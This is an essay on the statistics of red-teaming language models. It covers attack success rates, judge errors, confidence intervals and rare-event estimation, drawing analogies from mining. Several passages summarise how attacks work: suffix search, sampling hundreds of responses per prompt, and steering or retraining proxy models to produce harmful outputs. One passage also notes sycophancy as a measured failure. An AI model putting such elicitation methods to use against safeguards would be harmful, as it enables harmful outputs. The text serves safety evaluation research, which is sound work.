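The two models answered the same prompts, so a hard prompt can lower both refusal rates and leave the gap between them unchanged. Applying the larger error to both figures and treating them as unrelated would ignore this and make the 6.7-point gap look as if it could be due to chance. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its own comparisons between models, for which the ordinary design effect would correct in the wrong direction. Whether the gap is more than chance depends on how much it varies from prompt to prompt, which the two averages don't show.

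### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Four of the 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The numerator counts prompts, so it can't be divided by the number of responses. Users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. In one of the four cases, it reports that about half of the sampled responses were bad. The responses to that prompt therefore varied, but their chance of being bad still depended on the prompt.

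If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the sample contained between four and 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. If Anthropic instead flagged prompts by their average score, some unflagged prompts may also have had bad responses, so the upper limit is unknown.

### When two success rates can be compared

The phrase "attack success rate" does not specify the unit being counted. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually means the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is a harmful request, such as one for a guide to building a phishing website, and a tester may attempt each one hundreds of times.

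They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities have to be worth comparing. The tests need compatible definitions of success, a meaningful choice of goals and attack conditions, and the same rule for combining attempts into one result. The second, measurement validity, is that each test has to measure its intended probability accurately.

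The main example is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack searched for a string of text to add to each prompt, and the testers counted a single response to the final version. It succeeded on 31% of prompts. The other attack varied the model's settings to collect 392 responses per prompt, then used a scoring model to select the one most likely to count as a success. It succeeded on 89%.

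A prompt that succeeds on only 1% of responses has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. They conclude only that these figures can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also give the first attack 392 tries, using the strings it had found along the way.

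Repeating unmodified prompts can work about as well as using elaborate jailbreaks. In another published study, 31% of 160 unmodified prompts succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the same prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and many others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

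Some of those 160 prompts weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts may just mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

Judge errors can create a difference between two equally safe models. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will on average report

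*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

where *t* is the share of harmful responses it flags and *f* is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. But the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for one model, and *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3 for the other.

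For rare failures, the judge's false positive rate, *f*, matters far more than its true positive rate, *t*. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rate will be about 1.1% even if the judge catches every harmful one. For another model with the same true rate, the measured rate will be nearly twice as high if the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless responses.

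### The judge threshold is a cut-off too

A failure rate is the share of responses that score above a cut-off, so its unit is the single response. Suppose a judge gives four responses to a prompt scores of 0, 0, 0.25 and 1, and the cut-off is 0.75. One of the four responses is above it, so the failure rate is 25%. A tester who judged the whole prompt by its average score, 0.31, would pass it, while a tester who used the highest score would fail it.

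Red teamers usually compare each response with the judge threshold before averaging the results, whereas mines average the grade of the rock in a block before comparing it with the cut-off. Changing the judge threshold therefore changes every rate that red teamers calculate this way.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the judge matters by applying eight judges to the same responses. The responses came from two attacks on two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. One author also hand-labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack.

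For that attack, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. A threshold of 3 gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Another judge scored responses from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every threshold tried, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10. A threshold matters most when many responses have scores near it, just as a cut-off matters most when many blocks have grades near it.

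Two judges disagreed about which model was safer:

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels differ by only four responses out of 520 per model. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes against Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation classifies the response without the request and can flag a refusal as dangerous content because it mentions a bomb.

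After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference between the models was statistically significant only for OpenAI Moderation, and that difference was largely due to judge errors. A significance test accounts for chance in the sample, but not for a judge that makes different errors on different models.

The human labels are imperfect because they come from one person, and some depend on facts that person couldn't check. Some disagreements also reflect different ideas of harm. Matching refusal phrases counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, while under the human labels, fake news had to be believable enough to cause harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

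The stronger attack, which disables a model's tendency to refuse, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the weaker one according to all eight judges. The choice of judge is much more likely to change a conclusion when the rates are a few percent and the differences between them are even smaller.

### Prompts chosen to provoke failure

Krige could estimate a block's grade from samples because they were close to a random selection of the rock. Red teamers, by contrast, choose prompts they expect to cause failures. A larger sample of such prompts gives a more precise failure rate for that kind of prompt, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the rate in ordinary use.

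Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a model responds harmfully to 5% of malicious requests and to no others. Its failure rate across all requests is 0.005%. In a test made up only of malicious requests, the measured rate will approach 5% as the test grows, which is a thousand times the rate in use. But if real attackers refine their requests until 20% of them succeed, the same test understates their success rate by a factor of four.

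Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave almost the same result. Unless we assume some connection between the two kinds of prompt, finding no failures on a benchmark puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Most of the real queries were ordinary, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

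Selection can also favour some models over others. The prompt injection test that Anthropic reports uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which the testing company Gray Swan picked because they worked against several models. Models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse because people tailored attacks to them, and Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. It also warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

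The closest case in mining is tunnels that staff placed where earlier samples had been rich. This caused a bias that no later calculation could remove. Testers could in principle correct a failure rate by weighting each kind of prompt by how often it occurs in use, but they would need to know those frequencies, including for attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that testers could use to estimate them.

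## How can estimates near a cut-off be corrected or sharpened?

More trials reduce the errors near a cut-off, but trials cost money, and some failures are too rare to measure with any affordable number of trials. Testers can also correct each rate using the results for the other units, or sample in a way that produces more failures and then adjust the estimate for that sampling.

### Pulling noisy rates towards the average

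Shrinkage moves a noisy estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further the less data it rests on. The simplest version is Kelley's equation, which Truman Kelley worked out for educational tests in the 1920s:

corrected estimate = *ρ* × measured value + (1 − *ρ*) × group average.

The weight *ρ* is the share of variance in the measured values that comes from true differences. It is the same fraction as the slope used to predict the true grades of Krige's blocks from their listed grades. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) has a formula of the same form and notes that shrinkage helps most when *ρ* is small.

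In the example of 100 harm categories with 50 prompts each, chance causes almost three quarters of the variance, so *ρ* is about 0.28. The average rate is 0.75%. A category with one failure has a measured rate of 2%, which shrinks to about 1.1%. The estimate for a category with no failures rises from zero to 0.54%.

For counts of failures, statisticians often describe the spread of true rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the estimate is

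(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

The parameters of a beta distribution act like the results of earlier trials, with *a* failures and *b* harmless outputs. A beta distribution with the mean and variance of the 100 categories has an *a* of about 1 and a *b* of about 130. One failure in 50 prompts therefore gives an estimate of 2/181, or 1.1%, the same as Kelley's equation. The two methods always agree if they use the same mean and variance. With 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, the estimate would be about 1.9%, because the imaginary trials have little weight compared with 1,000 real ones.

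Medical statisticians have the same problem when they divide a clinical trial into subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) deals with trials with 10 to 30 subgroups, where readers tend to overinterpret the most extreme results, and notes that regulatory guidance also proposes shrinkage. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) applied shrinkage to the accuracy of language models on individual topics. They combined each topic's own score with a prediction based on the other topics, and gave the topic's own score more weight when it came from more questions. The combination had a lower average squared error than either part alone. However, harm rates are often much closer to zero than the accuracy rates they measured.

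A tester who knows the actual mix of true rates can estimate a category's rate more accurately than a straight-line formula does. In the example, 90 categories have a true rate of 0.5% and ten have 3%. A 3% category has exactly one failure in 50 prompts 33.7% of the time, and a 0.5% category does so 19.6% of the time. On average, 3.4 of the 3% categories and 17.6 of the 0.5% categories have one failure. A category with one failure therefore has a 3.4/21, or 16%, chance of being a 3% category, and the best estimate of its rate is 0.16 × 3% + 0.84 × 0.5%, or 0.90%.

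| Failures in 50 prompts | Measured rate | Kelley's equation | Best estimate | Chance of a 3% true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.54% | 0.58% | 3% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.09% | 0.90% | 16% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.65% | 1.85% | 54% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.20% | 2.70% | 88% |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.22 percentage points for the measured rates, 0.64 for Kelley's equation and 0.63 for the best estimates. So Kelley's equation gives nearly all of the improvement without using information about the two groups.

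Shrinkage makes the corrected rate for any particular category biased. If a tester repeated the test many times on a category with a true rate of 3%, the corrected rates would average only 1.43%. Someone who cares about one category, and chose it before seeing any results, may reasonably prefer the measured rate.

### Kriging

Kriging, named after Krige, is a form of shrinkage applied to rock that also takes account of where the samples are. In the simplest form of kriging, the engineer starts from the deposit's mean and adds a share of each nearby sample's difference from that mean.

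Suppose the mean grade is 2, and a sample with a grade of 10 lies at a distance from an unsampled spot where grades have a correlation of 0.4. Kriging from this sample alone gives an estimate of 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 for the spot, which is Kelley's equation with a *ρ* of 0.4. Suppose a second sample, with a grade of 6, lies on the other side of the spot and has a correlation of 0.4 with the spot and 0.2 with the first sample. Each sample gets a weight of a third, and the estimate is 2 + (8 + 4)/3 = 6. If the two samples were close together, with a correlation of 0.9, each would get a weight of only 0.21, because the second would add little new information.

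Mines more often use ordinary kriging, in which the weights on the samples must add up to 1. This avoids assuming a mean, but leaves no fixed value towards which a poor estimate could shrink. With few samples, ordinary kriging can therefore leave a large conditional bias, as it did in McLennan and Deutsch's simulation with four samples per block.

### Good estimates that give the wrong tonnage

An engineer can have the best available estimate for every block and still get the tonnage wrong by counting the estimates above the cut-off. Krige's relationship explains why. Group the blocks by their estimated grade. If the estimates have no conditional bias, the average true grade in each group equals the estimate, so

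variance of true grades = variance of estimates + average variance of true grades within a group.

Unless every estimate is exact, the last term is above zero, and the estimates vary less than the true grades. Mining engineers call this smoothing. It also occurs in the 100 harm categories, where the standard deviation is 0.41 percentage points for the best estimates and 0.75 for the true rates. The average excess over a 1% cut-off is 0.08 points for the best estimates and 0.20 for the true rates.

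Mining engineers disagree about whether to accept conditional bias in order to reduce smoothing. Krige held that they never should, according to Nowak and Leuangthong in *Conditional Bias in Kriging*. Isaaks argued in 2005 that estimates can't both be free of conditional bias and give the right totals, so an engineer who wants the right tonnage needs biased estimates. The variance formula supports Isaaks as long as each block gets a single estimate and the engineer counts the estimates above the cut-off.

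Nowak and Leuangthong agree with Isaaks, at least for total quantities. They simulated a gold deposit using data from more than 500 drill holes in British Columbia, so they knew the true grade of every block. They then estimated the blocks from 156 imaginary drill holes, using either 4 to 12 samples per block or 24 to 64. Using more samples reduced the conditional bias, but the estimates understated the metal above high cut-offs by as much as 70–80%, compared with 50–60% when using fewer. With 281 drill holes, the shortfalls were 30–50% with more samples and 20–30% with fewer. The number of samples per block made no appreciable difference at cut-offs up to the mean grade.

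This is weak support for biased estimates, because they missed more than half of the metal at high cut-offs even with 156 holes. The evidence also comes from a single simulated deposit.

Much of the dispute is about what the estimates are for. *Conditional bias in resource estimation* (2021) advises against using conditionally biased estimates for the final decision about where to send the rock, because nobody should base that decision on estimates they know to be wrong on average. The consultant Danny Kentwell points out that early in a project, the total tonnage and grade matter more than the accuracy of individual blocks.

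Kentwell also writes that smoothing typically overstates the tonnage at higher cut-offs. If the cut-off is high enough, the error reverses and smoothing understates the tonnage, as also happens with the change from points to blocks.

Change-of-support models, such as the affine and lognormal corrections, correct the distribution of grades but not the estimates for individual blocks. They give the total tonnage above the cut-off but don't identify the blocks that contain it. Uniform conditioning applies such a model within each large panel of rock to estimate the share of its small blocks that exceed the cut-off.

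Simulation keeps more of the detail. A program generates many possible versions of the deposit, each of which matches the samples at the sampled points and varies elsewhere as much as real rock does. The engineer applies the cut-off to every version and averages the tonnages. In Nowak and Leuangthong's test, the range of simulated metal totals included the true total.

### Adding up the chances

If a block is above the cut-off in 30 of 100 simulated versions, it has a 30% chance of being ore. Adding these chances over all blocks gives the average simulated tonnage. A tester can likewise estimate how many harm categories have true rates above the cut-off by adding up each category's chance of exceeding it.

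With a 1% cut-off, each of the 72.2 categories with no failures has only a 3% chance of being bad, but together they add 2.2 to the estimated number of bad categories. The 21 categories with one failure add 3.4, and the 6.8 with two or more add 4.4, which gives the correct total of 10.

| Method | Above 0.2% | Above 1% | Above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Counting measured rates | 27.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 |
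| Counting rates from Kelley's equation | 100 | 27.8 | 2.1 |
| Counting best estimates | 100 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Adding up the chances | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Kelley's equation and the best estimates have almost the same typical error, but at a 1% cut-off one method gives a count of categories four times as high as the other. The whole difference comes from the categories with one failure, whose estimated rate is 1.09% by one method and 0.90% by the other.

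An affine correction doesn't help either. To match the true variance, it multiplies each measured rate's distance from the mean by 0.53, which moves a rate of 2% to 1.4%. That is still above the cut-off, so the count stays at 27.8. The correction can change the count gradually in a mine, where grades take many different values, but a test with 50 prompts produces only a few different rates.

Adding up the chances gives the number of bad categories but doesn't identify them. If the developer investigates only the categories with two or more failures, that will be 6.8 categories on average, of which 4.4 are bad, and the other 5.6 bad ones will be missed. Investigating every category with at least one failure finds 7.8 of the ten bad ones but also includes 20 good ones. The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad category than to investigate a good one. If it is ten times worse,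 any category with more than a one-in-11 chance of being bad is worth investigating. This includes the categories with one failure, which have a 16% chance, but not those with none.

### When the assumed mix is wrong

A real tester wouldn't know the exact mix of true rates. If a tester has the two rates right but assumes that 30 categories are bad, the chances add up to about 23 on average, which is between the assumed number and the true one.

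The tester could assume 23 bad categories instead, recalculate the chances, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. This is empirical Bayes, which uses the data to estimate the mix as well as the individual rates. If the numbers of failures matched their averages exactly, the estimate would settle at ten. But in a single test of 100 categories, it would have a standard error of about five or six categories, even if the tester knew the two rates.

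Assuming the wrong shape for the mix of true rates can be worse. The beta distribution with *a* near 1 and *b* near 130 has the correct mean and variance, but it spreads the true rates smoothly instead of putting them in two groups. Under that assumption, the chances of exceeding 1% add up to about 26.

Or suppose that all 100 categories have a true rate of 0.75%, so none is above the cut-off. A tester who assumes the original two groups will still report about nine bad categories on average. The error would be hard to detect from the results, because an average of 69 categories would have no failures and 26 would have one, compared with 72 and 21 for the two groups. Chance alone changes the number of categories with no failures by four or five from one test to the next. A tester can repeat the calculation with several plausible mixes to see how much the answer depends on them, but can find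 out which mix is right only by collecting more data.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes outputs from a less safe model, the proposal model, and gives each one a weight to correct for the difference. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model produces output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the proposal model does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With *n* outputs from the proposal model,

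estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the tested model can. The proposal model produces *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), which cancels the *Q*(*x*) in the weight, so each harmful output contributes *P*(*x*) on average.

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal model gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful answer from the proposal model has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A sample of 500 answers from the proposal model will contain about 100 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise, and 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

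Real models give many kinds of harmful answers, and the method works badly if the proposal model rarely gives some of them. Suppose the tested model also gives a second kind of harmful answer four times in 10,000, but the proposal model gives it only once in 10,000. The true rate is now five in 10,000. The estimate is still unbiased, but about 95% of tests with 500 samples will contain no answer of the second kind, and will give an estimate of about a fifth of the true rate. In most of the others, a single answer with a weight of 4 will push the estimate to about 16 times the true rate.

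Angell and colleagues built their proposal models by activation steering. They averaged the original model's internal activity separately over safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference to its activity as it wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but also moves the proposal model further from the original. To limit that shift, they blended the two models' word probabilities or switched back to the original after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

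The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a larger advantage for sycophancy because it was rarer.

Angell and colleagues based their direct reference estimates on 10,000 answers per request, and these estimates are noisy too. Ten failures in 10,000 answers give a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, which biases the reference upwards. For requests with a true rate of one in 10,000, the remaining direct estimates average 1.6 in 10,000.

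An outside tester who can only send prompts and read the answers cannot use importance sampling, which requires the tested model's probability for each output, or steering, which requires access to the model's weights.

### Failures rarer than one in a million

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that steering requires examples of the harmful output, which may be hard to find if it is rare. They instead retrain the proposal model, using a signal that measures how close it is to producing the event before it has done so. During training, they limit how far the proposal model moves from the original so that a few outputs don't get enormous importance weights.

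They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular words, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, each estimate needed only 128 samples after training. For the rarest events, 95% of the estimates were within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the truth. The largest model they used had 2.6 billion parameters, and checking for a word is much easier than checking for harm.

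Other methods don't use a proposal model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers from the original model and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to become harmful, then copy answers in the likelier groups and drop some from the crowded ones. The copies share their group's weight, so if one answer represents 1% of the probability, the ten copies that replace it represent 0.1% each. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful.

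Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, so a poor grouping only makes it less precise. A tester who later changes the judge threshold can also reuse the same answers and weights. A proposal model tuned to the old threshold might rarely produce the outputs that count under the new one.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut an answer at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected that ending by a rule that favours unusual answers. They used this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

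### How wrong is an estimate of zero?

The usual ways of scoring estimates don't suit rare failures. If the true rate is one in a million, squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of one in ten million from a correct estimate. Comparing the logarithms of the estimated and true rates fixes this, but an estimate of zero then has an infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the score is

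∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*.

The small number *ε* keeps the score finite, and *α* sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If *ε* is negligible and *α* is 2, the score is ln(*p*/*q*) + *q*/*p* − 1. An estimate ten times too high then scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. If *α* is 1.5, both errors get the same score.

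Parulekar and Liu used the score to compare ways of estimating how often a given word fragment is a model's most likely next output over random inputs. One method recombines parts of the model's internal activity and tends to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-100-million chance is eight one-in-ten chances in a row, and its errors are more evenly balanced between overestimates and underestimates. With equal penalties for both, their method did better on two of three models and tied on the other. With *α* at 2, the method that overestimates did better. The better estimator therefore depends on how serious it is to miss a failure, and so does the number of failures that makes a harm category worth investigating.

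The models were small, with at most four layers, and even their reference rates were uncertain because they came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times.

### A lower limit without sampling error

Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit on the failure rate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a branching tree, with a known probability for each branch. Their program explores the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this sum, so the failure rate is at least that high, however badly the program searches.

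In tests with a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no failures, while the tree search usually found some. But the resulting lower limits on the failure rate ranged from only about 4 in 10³⁴ to just over one in a million. For one request about explosives, the true rate could be anywhere between the lower limit of 0.00006% and the upper limit of 4.9%, which still came from direct sampling and was about 80,000 times higher.

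The lower limit also depends on the judge. In most of the experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of a few listed terms, such as the name of an acid. The sum is exact for that definition, but an answer could mention the acid without giving useful instructions.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

These methods mostly estimate the failure rate of one prompt at a time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the rates for a few hundred prompts to predict the highest rate among many thousands.

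One method fits a curve to the ten highest failure rates among the prompts tested. On this curve, the logarithm of the highest rate shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10⁵ tries and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 again gives an exponent of 3.2 for 10,000 prompts, and then 2.56 for 100,000, which is a failure rate of 0.28%.

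A small error at the start of the curve grows as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had failed twice as often, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.94%, more than three times the original figure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one distribution to all the prompts instead of just the worst ten.

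They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

In most of these tests, the "failure rate" was the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which a tester can calculate exactly without sampling but which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 actual answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50%. When rates come from samples like these, the ten highest are high partly by chance, like the richest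 blocks on Krige's list.

Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the rates for individual prompts. They used the estimated rates for a random 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest rates among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both parts, so this was an easier test than predicting results for entirely new requests.

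Both forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, but they did not test how this would affect the forecasts.

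## What can a small red-teaming sample show, and how should it be reported?

A small red-teaming sample can show that a model fails often, but it usually can't show that failures are rare. If 50 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, so the result doesn't show that the rate is below 1%.

### The exact interval and the rule of three

If trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 trials, this chance is 60.5% if the failure rate is 1%, 7.7% if it is 5%, and 5% if it is 5.8%. At higher failure rates the chance is below 5%, so a tester who sees no failures in 50 trials and accepts a 5% risk of error can treat 5.8% as an upper limit on the failure rate.

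In general, the one-sided 95% upper limit after a clean result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, and the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

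The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to tests with failures. Nazeri and colleagues describe the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval as the rate at which *k* or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end as the rate at which *k* or fewer would have that chance.

| Failures in 50 prompts | Measured rate | 95% interval, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
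| 1 | 2% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.3% to 16.5% |

After one failure in 50 prompts, the interval's upper limit is about 200 times its lower limit. The upper limit after no failures is 7.1% here instead of 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error at each end. Nazeri and colleagues used 99% intervals, which would raise this limit to 10.1%. A report that gives an upper limit should therefore state the confidence level and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

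Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. It is usually wider than necessary. For example, with 50 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the 95% interval contains the true rate 98.6% of the time.

The 95% describes how often the method's intervals contain the true rate over many tests. It isn't the probability that a particular category's true rate lies inside its interval, which depends on how common different failure rates are, as in the calculations for the 100 harm categories.

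### How many clean prompts are enough?

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how often a model with a given true failure rate would pass a test with no failures. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of this is 59.4% with 520 prompts. Bringing it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or 299 if the true rate is 1%.

These are also the numbers of prompts that must all pass to bring the upper limit below 0.1% and 1%, because both calculations use the same formula. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a rate of 1% if every prompt passes. None can rule out 0.1% at the same confidence, because the largest has only 2,100 prompts.

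Requiring no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts and being rejected. If the tester instead runs 473 prompts and allows one failure, that model's chance of rejection falls to 8%, while a model at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time.

Comparing two models takes much larger samples. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and tests each version on 520 prompts. The expected numbers of failures are 5.2 and 2.6, a difference of 2.6 with a standard deviation of about 2.8. In Kaur's simulations, a test with a 5% false positive rate detects the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Raising this detection rate, called the test's power, to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the test is also meant to detect an increase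 in the failure rate.

520 prompts can be enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but far too few to show that it is half the previous model's. The comparison is easier when failures are common. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites have at least 80% power to detect a halving. Giving both models the same prompts may also help if some prompts are hard for both, a benefit that Kaur's calculation leaves out because it treats the two models' results as unrelated.

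### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another. It is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For a clean result,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

Suppose the true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. Multiplying the initial odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance.

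For exactly one failure, the likelihood ratio is

(higher rate/lower rate) × [(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 1.54 in this example. The higher rate would then have a 61% chance. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of rates, always starting from 50%.

| Rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after no failures in 520 | Chance of the higher rate after one failure in 520 |
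|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

If failures are very rare, a clean result hardly changes the odds between two possible failure rates, because it is likely at either rate. A single failure can double the odds of the higher rate, because it is twice as likely at that rate. As the rates rise, a clean result becomes less likely and so more informative. Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13%.

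This is correct, but "stronger" needs a qualification. In the first two rows, one failure also makes the higher rate less likely. At a rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. As Kaur also notes, a single failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, which is a narrow range.

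A single failure matters much more if the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all. Suppose a tester reproduces a harmful answer using a procedure with a 1% false positive rate. The finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. Thousands of prompts without a failure are weak evidence that it lacks the capability, because a model that rarely reveals it would probably pass them too.

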